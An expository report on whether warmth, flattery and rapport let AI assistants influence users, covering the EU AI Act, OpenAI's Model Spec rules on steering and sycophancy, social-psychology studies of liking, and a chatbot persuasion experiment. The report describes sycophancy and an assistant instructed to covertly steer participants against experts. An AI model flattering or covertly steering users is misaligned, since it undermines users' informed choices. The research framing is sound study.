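# Rapport, warmth and user liking as a channel of AI influence

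## Warmth and the rules against manipulation

People are more likely to agree to a request from someone they like, and sometimes more likely to believe that person. Psychologists have long studied this effect between people. It may also arise with AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which greet users cheerfully, encourage them and often remember what they wrote weeks ago. Companies that build assistants publish rules against manipulating users, and the European Union has banned some manipulative uses of AI. These rules are harder to apply to friendliness than to an assistant's statements, because a careful reader can check statements for falsehoods and omissions, but friendliness contains no claim to check.

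Suppose a customer called Leila asks the shopping assistant on a retailer's website whether a dehumidifier would clear the damp in her bedroom. The assistant greets her by name and tells her that this is a really smart question, which most people ask only after mould has appeared. It then recommends one of the retailer's dehumidifiers because it draws twelve litres of water a day from the air, suits a room the size of hers and runs quietly enough to sleep beside. It ends by wishing her better sleep soon.

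The twelve litres, the room size and the noise level are reasons to buy the machine. Any of them could be false, and Leila could look them up or compare them with a rival machine. Her name, the compliment and the kind wish give her no reason to buy it. Without them, the case for the machine would be just as strong, though Leila might be less inclined to act on it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. If Leila did ask the right question, the compliment told her something, and a human adviser's friendly manner can be some evidence of goodwill. The point about room size is a reason that depends on knowing something about Leila. This is *personalisation*, fitting a message to a particular user by using information about them.

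### Terms

*Liking* is a person's positive feeling towards whoever, or whatever, is addressing them, so it belongs to Leila. *Warmth* belongs to the message and consists of cues of friendliness and goodwill in its manner, as distinct from its content. A message can be full of such cues without making the reader like its sender. *Rapport* is a sense of mutual attention and ease that builds up between two parties in conversation, so one greeting by name is warm but hardly amounts to rapport. The psychologists Linda Tickle-Degnen and Robert Rosenthal, in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (1990), divided rapport into mutual attention, positive feeling and coordination. They argued that positive feeling matters more early in an acquaintance and coordination matters more later.

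*Compliance* is doing what someone asks, whether or not any belief has changed, as when Leila buys the machine because the assistant suggested it. *Persuasion* is a change in belief or attitude caused by a message or conversation, as when she comes to think that dehumidifiers cure damp. *Reliance* is following an AI's advice when making a decision. These often occur together, but Leila might buy the machine while doubting that it will work, or believe everything the assistant said about damp and still not buy it. An experiment in which warmth raises compliance therefore doesn't show whether warmth changes anyone's mind.

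*Flattery* is praise of a person or their work that aims to please, deserved or not. *Sycophancy* is endorsing what a user believes or does because it pleases them, even when the user is wrong. The compliment on Leila's question is flattery. If she had written that a dehumidifier would mend a leaking roof and the assistant had agreed, that would have been sycophancy. *Relationship-seeking* is AI behaviour that invites a social bond, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. *Manipulation* usually means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

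The remaining term, *competence*, means how able and knowledgeable a speaker seems. It comes from research on how people judge each other. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Solomon Asch read students a list of traits and asked what a person with those traits would be like. The list was the same for two groups except for one word in the middle, which was "warm" for one group and "cold" for the other. About nine in ten of those who heard "warm" expected the person to be generous, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who heard "cold".

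In *Universal Dimensions of Social Cognition* (2007), Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick built findings of this kind into a general model in which people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. In this model, warmth means whether someone seems to have good intentions, and competence means whether they seem able to act on them. People tend to judge warmth first and give it more weight. They pity those who seem warm but incompetent, envy those who seem competent but cold, and admire those who seem both.

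To give Leila good advice, an adviser must be on her side and know about damp. On this model, a friendly tone could matter a good deal in a sales conversation because it bears on whether the adviser is on her side. But it is poor evidence of that, because the retailer chose the tone and wants to sell dehumidifiers.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The prohibition applies when such a technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

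Leila's compliment would fall well outside the ban, because it is in plain view and an unneeded dehumidifier is a nuisance at worst. A companion app that used months of affection to get a lonely user to hand over savings would be a more serious candidate. The harm would be clear enough, and the dispute would probably be about whether affection counts as a purposefully manipulative technique. Article 5 does not mention friendliness, praise or liking.

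### OpenAI's rules on steering and flattery

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, goes into far more detail in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives the rules different levels of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in conversation. Users, and developers who build products on OpenAI's models, can switch off a user-level rule if they do so explicitly. Even a hint, such as a user's casual tone, can override a guideline. OpenAI replaced this edition a year later and cut most of its guidance on style, so the older text is the better record of how the company has thought about tone.

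Manipulation appears near the top, among the commitments that OpenAI calls red lines. The working rule comes later, under the heading "Don't have an agenda". The assistant must never steer a user, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI says steering could include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. All but the first concern information that the assistant gives or withholds. A warm tone could fall only under psychological manipulation, which the rule doesn't define or illustrate.

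The 2025 Spec allows the assistant to argue openly for a view, at least when the user wants it to. In one worked example, a user declares that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind. The approved reply makes the case for taxes, and the rejected one politely declines to try. The accompanying note reads "Most persuasion is permitted by request". Users can also ask for a one-sided essay on almost any opinion. Without such a request, the assistant should correct errors and then let the matter drop. If a user insists that the Earth is flat, it should state the scientific consensus once more and not press further. The first Model Spec had a blunter default, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* as "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

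The assistant may also bring up a user's own goals. In another example, a user who is sick of their job wants a resignation letter for the next day. In the approved reply, the assistant holds off on the letter and reminds the user that they had earlier described saving for a home as a top priority. OpenAI states that the intention in such cases is never to persuade, only to get user and assistant back on the same page. But it is hard to read the reply as anything but an open, well-meant attempt to change what the user does the next day. The attempt seems acceptable because the remembered detail is a reason, and one that came from the user.

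A root-level rule forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI. If someone on the free plan mentions that money is tight and asks about upgrading, the assistant should compare the plans fairly and add that the free one may well be enough. But the rule on steering covers the assistant's own agenda, not a retailer's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop instructs the assistant not to mention competitors and to steer the conversation to the shop's products, and the approved reply does so. The retailer in Leila's case could give the same instruction. It could not count on OpenAI's approval for lying to her outright, since OpenAI warns that misleading people with its models may break its usage policies.

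Another example is about confidentiality but also bears on warmth. A company tells its customer service assistant that it cannot give refunds, that it should use "empathetic language" when it turns customers down, and that it may disclose the refund policy but not the instruction about empathy. OpenAI approves a reply that says only that the assistant is not authorised to give refunds, and marks one that mentions the empathetic language as a violation. The 2025 text thus treats a script for sounding sympathetic as an ordinary trade secret. That is defensible, since human staff often follow such scripts and aren't expected to disclose them. Even so, the customer isn't told that the company instructed the assistant to sound sympathetic.

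OpenAI has a separate rule against flattery. It writes that the assistant exists to help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them ...". The factual part of an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and a user who asks for a critique should get a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The assistant should not tell white lies either. If a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the assistant should not tell him that she surely will. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because of faults of this kind.

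In the example given with the sycophancy rule, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. Both the approved reply and the rejected one are full of praise. The approved one compliments the poem's "unexpected specificity", calls it "a unique and evocative moment" and suggests an improvement. The rejected one compliments its vivid image and its mood. OpenAI faults the rejected reply for not pointing out the missing syllable pattern, an omission that a reader can check for. OpenAI doesn't object to the compliments in either reply, and no note in the example addresses whether they were deserved or what they were for.

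### OpenAI's rules on tone

OpenAI wants its assistant to be friendly. Under the 2025 Spec's "Be warm" guideline, the assistant should bring kindness, humour and "a frank, genuine friendliness" to conversations, and aim to leave users energised, inspired and perhaps smiling. Elsewhere, the Spec allows the assistant to tell people that it "is rooting for you". If a user confides that the assistant is their favourite AI, the approved reply is to promise to keep the secret, thank them and look forward to many more conversations. Replying that a language model has no use for being a favourite counts as a violation.

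Some of the examples hold the information nearly constant and vary only the manner. In one, a user asks how two apps can agree on a secret key over an open network, and all three sample replies name the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. OpenAI accepts the reply that explains it with evident pleasure ("That's the clever part!"). It rejects another, a gushing account of numbers whirling in an intricate dance, as performative. It also rejects the third, which is correct and plain, conceding that it is a good answer but objecting to the "dry tone". In a similar example about planetary orbits, OpenAI faults a reply for "accuracy but detachment". OpenAI does more than tolerate warmth in these cases, since it treats a neutral manner as an error.

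It also sets limits. By default, the assistant should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, and should not assume familiarity, use saccharine language or therapy speak, or make personal comments that nobody asked for. For example, a user who wants the weather forecast should not be told that the day is perfect for someone with her sense of style. These are all guidelines, so users and developers can relax them. Greeting a user by name would clearly be acceptable. The compliment on Leila's question is less clear-cut because it is unprompted, but it is more about the question than about her, and the approved replies contain many similar remarks.

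The limit on closeness is stricter. The root-level rule "Respect real-world ties" bars any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human company. The assistant may not start a flirtation or escalate emotional closeness. If a user feels lonely in the evening, it can offer to listen, but it should not say that talking to them makes it so happy and that they are so special to it. Under the same rule, if a user asks whether to break up with a partner, the assistant should help them think without giving the verdict. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17, including encouraging offline relationships and taking extra care with romantic roleplay.

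This rule and one other come closest to treating warmth as a form of power over the user. Under "Be responsible", OpenAI describes the assistant as "an ever-patient, always-available entity", and wants it to consider how its replies affect people "both emotionally and practically" and to be mindful of the trust they place in it. The examples under it concern a grieving son or daughter and a student who has just got into law school, and in each the rejected reply is too cold, though the wording could also be read as covering Leila's purchase.

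### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two texts and reports that the red lines are unchanged, so the commitment against manipulation stands. Most of the detailed guidance on style is gone. "Love humanity" and "Be curious" are no longer separate sections, which Mowshowitz regrets, arguing that loving humanity was never a matter of style.

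*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, reports that style is to depend more on users' preferences, replacing the earlier detailed guidance. This is appealing because people differ in how much cheerfulness they can tolerate. But a user who enjoys compliments may get more of them, and the people who most enjoy a friendly manner are presumably the ones it influences most.

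Other additions are in tension with this. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and wants its own model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. The remedy is again better information and more reflection. But Leila could have all the relevant facts about dehumidifiers and time to think them over, and still lean towards the machine because the assistant was nice to her.

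According to Newsroom America, the new edition also says that past conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz summarises the instructions: adjust to what the context shows, do not overgeneralise from it, do not let it override the details of a request, do not reveal private information, and where possible work the context in silently or naturally. The guidance treats memories as evidence of what the user wants, but they may also make people feel known and like the assistant better.

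None of these provisions on tone requires anyone to find out whether a warm reply changes what the user decides. OpenAI checks its models against the Spec and admits that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released the first full version of the company's Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that measure how well models follow the document. Because these tests check replies against the rules, a warm reply passes where the rule is to be warm. To learn whether the greeting and the compliment made Leila more likely to buy, someone would have to give them to some customers, withhold them from others and compare sales.

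## How liking changes compliance and belief between people

Psychologists have made comparisons of this kind for decades, using a friendly or unfriendly research assistant instead of a chatbot. They have fairly good evidence that liking someone makes people more willing to do that person a favour, but weaker evidence that it changes what people believe. A classic experiment found a modest effect on belief, which may have come from something other than liking. The effect shrank within ten days among readers who had little reason to think hard. Other studies found that liking had no effect on compliance, and in one of these an unpleasant man changed more minds than a pleasant one.

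### What makes people like one another

The psychologist Robert Cialdini spent a long time observing salespeople, fundraisers and others whose jobs depend on getting people to agree, including what they taught their trainees. He reasoned that they keep the techniques that work and drop the rest, so the most common techniques should point to the strongest influences. In *The Business of Influence*, Rhoads and Cialdini group most of what he saw under six principles. Five are reciprocity, consistency, authority, scarcity and social validation (following what other people do). The sixth is liking, which means that people prefer to say yes to those they know and like.

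That reasoning is limited, since a salesperson can keep up a useless habit for years if it does no harm. But Rhoads and Cialdini also cite studies of buyers. At a Tupperware party, a hostess invites friends to her home to look at the company's containers and gets a share of the profits. In one study, the strength of a guest's tie to the hostess accounted for twice as much of the variation in likelihood of buying as the guest's preference for the product. Guests may buy partly out of obligation, because friends owe one another favours and the guests know that the hostess profits.

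Most salespeople meet their customers as strangers, so they first have to get the customers to like them. Similarity can help. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a researcher who mailed a survey under names resembling the recipients' own, so that Robert Greer, for example, received his from Bob Gregar. This nearly doubled the response, though it doesn't show that recipients liked the sender. Being on the same side also helps, which is why a car salesman may pretend to fight his manager on the customer's behalf. Praise helps too, even when the recipient can see that the flatterer wants something.

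People also come to like each other through self-disclosure, or telling someone about themselves. *Self-disclosure and liking* (1994), a meta-analysis by Nancy Collins and Lynn Carol Miller, found three links between the two. People who confide intimate things tend to be liked more than people who confide less. People confide more in those they already like. They also come to like someone because they have confided in them, which suggests that a good listener could become liked while revealing very little. The links varied with the study's design, the type of disclosure and the discloser's gender.

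### Saying yes to someone likeable

Burger and colleagues (2001), in *The effect of fleeting attraction on compliance to requests*, tested how little liking it takes to affect compliance. In their first study, some participants chatted for a few minutes with a confederate (a member of the research team posing as another participant), while others only sat quietly in a room with the confederate. Both groups were more likely to agree to the confederate's later request than participants who had done neither. A second study found the same effect for sitting quietly, along with evidence against the alternative explanations that the contact had put people in a good mood or primed them to be helpful.

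The third study varied similarity. According to PsyBlog's *The Influence of Fleeting Attraction*, participants chose 20 adjectives from a list of 50 to describe themselves, then saw another participant's supposed choices, which matched 17, 10 or 3 of their own. On the way out, they met this person in the corridor and were asked to read an eight-page essay and write a page of feedback. Of those who thought the person similar to themselves, 77% agreed, compared with 60% in the neutral group and 43% of those who thought the person dissimilar.

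The gap between the similar and dissimilar groups is 34 percentage points. The similar group gave about 3.3 yeses for every no and the dissimilar group about 0.75, an odds ratio of roughly 4.4, which is a large effect for a few adjectives. But compared with the neutral group, seeming different lowered compliance as much as seeming similar raised it, by 17 points each. Any experiment that compares a likeable person with a disagreeable one can likewise overstate how much likeability adds over neutrality. A retailer deciding how its assistant should greet Leila is presumably choosing between warm and neutral, so the 17-point gap between the similar and neutral groups is the better guide.

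Burger and colleagues explain their results by proposing that people usually agree to requests from friends and, without much thought, do the same for a stranger who gives them a passing feeling of friendship. Burger and Caldwell (2011) extend this explanation to a stranger who "simply acts like a friend". They cite an experiment in which people complied more often after a short dialogue with the requester than after listening to a monologue, presumably because friends take turns talking.

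*Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (Baron, 1971) found that liking made a significant difference to compliance only when the request was large. Baron led 60 women students to like or dislike a confederate by making her appear to agree or disagree with them on all 12 items of a questionnaire and to have a high or low opinion of them. The confederate then asked some students to drop off a notebook at their own dormitory, and others to carry several heavy books back to the library. The largest request was to return the books, borrow them again in the student's own name and keep them until the confederate could collect them. If people used liking as a shortcut, we would expect the opposite result, because trivial requests hardly deserve careful thought.

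One possible reason is that almost anyone will carry a notebook, so liking can add little. Another is that people want to please those they like and will go to some trouble to do it, which would be a motive compatible with careful thought. Baron had only ten students for each combination of liking and request, so his result is suggestive at best. The explanation of these effects is less settled than the effects themselves. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, writes that researchers still disagree about why particular techniques work, and that Cialdini's six principles fit some techniques poorly, such as those that work through emotion.

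A friendly manner can also fail to get people to cooperate. In *The effects of liking on informational elements in investigative interviews*, Hwang and Matsumoto (2020) had 159 people either steal a cheque and lie about it, or look at the cheque and tell the truth. Interviewers then asked all of them the same questions. In half of the sessions, the interviewer nodded, smiled and murmured encouragement, about 33 times on average. In the rest, the interviewer gave almost no such signs. Truth-tellers gave fewer relevant details to the friendly interviewers.

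Rapport, which interviewers and interviewees rated afterwards, had the opposite association, with higher ratings going with more detail. Hwang and Matsumoto varied the interviewer's manner, so what they call liking is closer to what this report calls warmth. Their result is a reason not to treat warmth and rapport as interchangeable. But they randomly assigned only the interviewer's manner, not the level of rapport, so the association may exist because talkative interviewees produced better rapport.

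### Favours and obligation

A favour may make people like the person who does it, and it also puts them in that person's debt. In 1971, Dennis Regan tried to separate these effects. As Rhoads and Cialdini recount, a confederate called Joe gave some participants a bottle of cola and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets from him. He made an average return of 500% on the cola. Participants who had received nothing bought more tickets if they liked Joe more, but among those who had received the cola, liking made no difference.

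Regan's result limits the liking principle, because liking Joe affected people's compliance only when he had not done them a small favor. A gift from a salesperson may therefore work even on customers who don't like the salesperson.

Later studies reached a different conclusion. In *The Mediating Roles of Liking and Obligation*, Goei, Lindsey and colleagues (2003) measured liking and obligation in 73 women students to find out which connected a favour to later compliance. Shaw (2008), in *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance*, reports that they found liking to be the stronger link. She objects that neither they nor Regan had controlled the two independently, and she ran three experiments to do so.

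In Shaw's first experiment, a confederate who was shelving books told arriving students that the study had moved and walked them to the new room. On the way, the confederate asked them to come back afterwards and help with the books. At the door, the confederate bumped into somebody coming out and either apologised kindly, swore at them or said nothing. The odds of coming back to help were 4.5 times as high after the apology as after no remark. Swearing did not reduce compliance, perhaps because many of the students seemed to find it funny. Each group had only 20 students, and the overall comparison of the three groups fell just short of statistical significance.

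Shaw concludes from the three experiments that a favour does not increase compliance if the recipient dislikes the giver, which directly contradicts Regan. The favours differed, however. A bottle of cola is more clearly a gift than directions to a room, and people may feel obliged to repay a gift whoever gives it. Neither set of results is strong enough to refute the other. Together, they suggest that liking can raise compliance, but that a sense of debt may sometimes raise it without liking.

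### Two routes to persuasion

People can buy a raffle ticket from Joe without having an opinion about the raffle. Most research on whether liking changes opinions draws on a theory of how much people think about what they read and hear.

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo describe two routes to persuasion in their *elaboration likelihood model*. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message, for example by checking its claims against what one knows or coming up with objections. When people are both able and motivated to do this, their attitudes depend mainly on how good the arguments are, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. When people lack the time, knowledge or interest, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues that are easier to judge, such as whether the speaker seems likeable or expert. The two routes are ends of a scale, and most thinking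 falls between them.

Likeability can be more than a peripheral cue in this model. A dentist's kindness is a good reason to choose her, and a careful patient would weigh it along with her qualifications. Liking might also bias people's thinking by making a friendly speaker's arguments seem better than they are. *Central and Peripheral Routes*, by the model's originators, traces the idea of separate kinds of persuasion back to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. It also notes the similarity to Herbert Kelman's distinction between identification, where people adopt a view because of their relationship with whoever holds it, and internalisation, where they adopt it because it fits their own values.

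In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested students' reactions to arguments attributed to either a Princeton professor or a high school student. Macmillan's textbook figure *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion* shows that students with a reason to think about the issue found strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, and the professor no more persuasive than the high school student. Students with no such reason found the professor more persuasive, and the quality of the arguments made no difference. The experiment supports the general theory, but it varied the speaker's apparent competence, so it doesn't show whether liking works the same way.

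Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), systematic thinking requires both attention and the wish to give it, whereas people can apply heuristics, or rules of thumb, almost automatically. On either theory, Leila has some protection, because her damp bedroom and the money she is spending give her good reason to compare the dehumidifier's features with her needs. But if she doesn't know enough about dehumidifiers to judge those features, a friendly manner could count for more.

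Familiarity could weaken her protection in another way. In the first of two experiments in *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, Garcia-Marques and Mackie made some participants familiar with a message by repeating its content in an unrelated task. These participants then responded similarly to weak and strong arguments, while participants new to the material told them apart. Because the participants were familiar with the message rather than a person, the result only hints that people may scrutinise a familiar speaker less.

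Some psychologists reject the division into two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue for a single process in which people use facts about the speaker and facts about the issue in the same way, as evidence for a conclusion. On this view, "she seems to be on my side" is a premise like any other. It may look like a lazy shortcut in experiments only because it is shorter and easier to take in than the arguments. The dispute affects how much to worry about friendliness, because if liking works as evidence, the main question about a friendly adviser is whether liking them is good evidence for what they say.

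### Chaiken's experiments on likeable speakers

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested whether people use the rule that they generally agree with those they like. In her first experiment, 183 students at the University of Massachusetts read what appeared to be an interview with a university administrator. The administrator called undergraduates responsible and mature in one version, and irresponsible and immature in the other. He then gave two or six arguments, either for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for switching the university from semesters to trimesters.

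Chaiken told some students that they would discuss the administrator's topic at a later session, and told others that they would discuss a different topic. She expected the first group to weigh his arguments and the second to rely on whether they liked him. The table shows the average shift towards his view on a 15-point scale.

| Students expected to discuss | Likeable, six arguments | Likeable, two arguments | Unlikeable, six arguments | Unlikeable, two arguments |
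|---|---|---|---|---|
| His topic | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| A different topic | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Among students who expected to discuss a different topic, the likeable man shifted opinion by 2.59 points on average and the unlikeable man by 1.18. Among those who expected to discuss his topic, the averages were 2.48 and 1.88, a difference that could easily be chance. These students responded to the number of arguments instead. The pattern matches Chaiken's prediction but doesn't establish it. The prediction requires each effect to be reliably larger in one group than in the other, and both differences were well short of significance (p = 0.25 for likeability and p = 0.24 for the number of arguments).

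The experiment gives firmer support to the simpler claim that likeable people are more persuasive. Across all the students, the likeable man shifted opinion about one point further than the unlikeable one, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, calculated from Chaiken's test statistic. Liking may also matter to careful readers when there are few arguments. In the top row of the table, the unlikeable man did slightly better than the likeable one with six arguments but far worse with two. Each figure comes from only 20 to 26 students, so this may be noise.

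About ten days later, someone telephoned the students, claiming to run a campus opinion survey. Those who had expected to discuss the administrator's topic had mostly kept their new opinions. Among those who had expected a different topic and had read the likeable version, the average shift had fallen from 2.59 points to 1.65. The drop was largest among those who had read only two of his arguments, from 1.98 to 0.70. Chaiken's explanation is that people who think about the arguments have reasons to support their opinions later, while people who agree because they like the speaker have few.

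Chaiken also doubted that liking was the cause. The students rated the likeable man as more expert, more trustworthy, more sincere and less biased, as well as warmer. Those who thought him more expert changed their opinions more, but how warm and friendly they found him had little connection with how much they changed. His kind words about undergraduates may therefore have persuaded them by making him seem more knowledgeable about sleep and semesters. Warmth would then affect belief through perceived competence, and researchers who varied only warmth could easily miss this unless they measured both perceived warmth and perceived competence.

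In the second experiment, 80 University of Toronto students read a speech in favour of the trimester system, given by either a likeable man with one argument or an unlikeable man with five. When the switch to trimesters was several years off, the likeable man shifted opinion by 4.68 points and the unlikeable man by 2.18. When it could come the following year, the unlikeable man did slightly better, by 3.73 to 2.78, though that difference could be chance. This time, the personal relevance of the issue significantly affected which speaker did better. But because likeability and number of arguments varied together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of liking. The likeable man had won favour by praising Toronto at Vancouver's expense, and the students rated him as warmer but less sincere.

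### The grasshopper experiment

Liking someone might even make a change of mind less likely. In 1965, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues tried to persuade army reservists to eat fried grasshoppers, arguing that a mobile army needs to know about survival foods. *On Eating Fried Grasshoppers*, a university teaching summary of the study, describes how the speaker showed his character by being either pleasant or unpleasant to an assistant who brought in eels by mistake. Each man then got a plate of grasshoppers and instructions to try at least one. Some were also offered 50 cents.

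About half of the men ate a grasshopper whether the speaker was pleasant or not, so his manner had no visible effect on compliance. But the men who heard the unpleasant speaker became more favourable towards grasshoppers than those who heard the pleasant one, and the difference was clearer among men who had not been offered money.

Zimbardo explained this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. A man who eats a grasshopper for a pleasant officer can tell himself he did it to be obliging. Without that excuse, a man who eats one for an unpleasant officer eases the discomfort by deciding that grasshoppers aren't so bad. Fifty cents would be another excuse, which fits the smaller difference among the men offered money.

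The explanation for this finding applies to people who have already done something they would rather not have done, whereas Chaiken's students had only read an interview. The finding therefore doesn't mean that rude people are generally more persuasive. But it gives a reason why people can comply without changing their beliefs. Someone who does a thing because they like the person asking already has an explanation for doing it, so they don't need to change their mind about the thing itself.

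### Liking by e-mail

In these experiments the speaker was usually in the room or had at least a described life and job. Text from a stranger gives readers much less to like. *Social Influence Online* (Guadagno, Muscanell and colleagues, 2013) found that a likeable requester did not win more compliance online. Social validation did influence people in the same study, so they were not ignoring the request. One null result can't rule out a small effect, but this was a direct test of the liking principle in text.

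Earlier research on persuasion by Rosanna Guadagno and Cialdini suggests a reason. In a book chapter also called *Social Influence Online*, Guadagno (2013) describes how students discussed a proposed university exam with a confederate of their own sex, either face to face or by e-mail. The confederate argued for the exam, and the researchers then measured the students' attitudes to it. Women were more persuaded face to face than by e-mail, and those who liked the confederate more were more persuaded, but only when they had met in person. Men were about equally persuaded either way.

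Guadagno argues that e-mail makes it harder for women to form a bond because it removes expressions, gestures and tone of voice. In a follow-up, meeting in person first reduced e-mail's disadvantage for women. Men who had first competed with the confederate were more persuaded by e-mail than face to face, apparently because e-mail let them concentrate on the arguments and forget the rival. E-mail could therefore weaken a bad impression as well as a good one.

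Even a small sign of a person behind the text can increase compliance. Guadagno describes an experiment by Nicolas Guéguen and Céline Jacob in which more people agreed to fill in a questionnaire about their eating habits when the e-mail included a photograph of the sender. An assistant such as Leila's has no face or past meeting to draw on, but it can answer her at once and keep the conversation going. Their exchanges are therefore closer than a single e-mail to the short in-person dialogues that raised compliance.

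## Experiments that add warmth to a chatbot

Researchers have begun testing chatbots much as psychologists tested people, giving everyone the same information and varying how warmly the chatbot delivers it. The results are mixed. In one experiment, praise and emojis made a chatbot less persuasive unless it also referred to the user's background, and had no visible effect on people's decisions. In another experiment by the same researchers, similar cues made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A second team found that people gave false medical claims more credence when they came from a chattier chatbot. The teams varied different things and measured different outcomes, which explains some of the disagreement but probably not all.

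### The flood-barrier experiment

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people in the United Kingdom read an expert assessment of a flood-defence project in a fictional city. The city, Harborview, faces worsening floods and may install StormShield, a system of barriers that adjusts itself when sensors predict a change in the water level. The experts recommend setting aside a budget to cover the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

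Participants then asked questions of an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers had instructed it to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks, without openly disagreeing with them or recommending a decision. They wrote its counterarguments in advance and used the same ones for every participant. This precaution is useful because training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. After the conversation, participants decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

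The neutral assistant answered each question in one sentence, explained the answer in three bullet points and encouraged the user to reconsider the budget. The warm assistant did the same, but opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. Half of the assistants of each type also said they would explain the matter in terms of the user's job, studies or hobbies, and then drew analogies from them.

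These references are a form of personalisation, but they differ from the advice about the size of Leila's bedroom. A chatbot might compare flood barriers to a hospital ward when talking to a nurse, which could help her follow the argument but gives her no further reason to doubt the experts.

Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion as the drop in each person's confidence in the experts from before the conversation to after it. Someone who went from 70 to 55 would score 15, and a higher score means a larger move in the direction the assistant was arguing. The table shows the average drop for each version, adjusted for small differences between the groups in personality, chatbot use and knowledge of AI. The last column covers only people who initially approved the budget.

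| Assistant | Rated warmth (1 to 7) | Drop in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no background references | 4.24 | 11.75 | 60.3% |
| Neutral, with background references | 4.73 | 4.16 | 54.2% |
| Warm, no background references | 5.37 | 4.04 | 57.5% |
| Warm, with background references | 5.46 | 8.15 | 56.4% |

The plainest assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or background references cut its effect by about two-thirds, but adding both cut it by less than one-third. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present. The researchers' main model expresses it as follows, where W is 1 for a warm assistant and 0 for a neutral one, and B is 1 for an assistant that refers to the user's background and 0 for one that doesn't:

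Drop in confidence = baseline − 7.16W − 7.06B + 11.25WB

Compared with the plain assistant, warmth alone makes the drop 7.16 points smaller, and background references alone make it 7.06 points smaller. Added together, these effects would make an assistant with both 14.22 points less persuasive, but a positive interaction of 11.25 points reduces the difference to 2.97.

The table gives a slightly larger difference, 8.15 − 11.75 = −3.60. The two figures differ because the main model controls for participants' ratings of their trust in the assistant, so −2.97 is the difference between people with equal trust. Without those ratings, the coefficients are −7.71, −7.58 and 11.69, which add up to −3.60. The −3.60 figure is the better estimate of the effect of adding both features, because it includes any effect they have through trust.

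The difference of −3.60 is not statistically significant (p = 0.285). Its 95% confidence interval runs from −10.20 to 3.00, so the assistant with both features could be considerably less persuasive than the plain one or slightly more so. The result establishes that the combination is more persuasive than we would expect from the two separate effects, but not that it fully restores persuasiveness.

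The experiment also does not show that warmth generally reduces persuasion. Averaged over assistants with and without background references, warmth reduced the drop by 1.86 points, which is well within the range of chance. Among assistants without background references, warmth reduced the drop by 7.71 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. This is about as large as the advantage that Chaiken's likeable administrator had over his unlikeable counterpart, but in the opposite direction. Among assistants with background references, warmth increased the drop by 3.99 points, which could easily be chance.

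Even the 7.71 points may be an overestimate. The researchers calculated that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of warmth alone only if that effect was about a third larger than the one they found. Studies with somewhat too few participants to detect an effect reliably tend to overestimate it when they find it, because estimates that chance has inflated are more likely to reach statistical significance.

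### Why the plain assistant persuaded most

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant seemed cold but competent. They cite earlier research in which people who wanted to be accurate were more persuaded by cold but competent sources than by warm but incompetent ones. Judging a flood budget requires accuracy. Other research has found that emoticons make people seem less competent in formal settings. The praise may also have made participants suspect that the assistant was trying to win them over.

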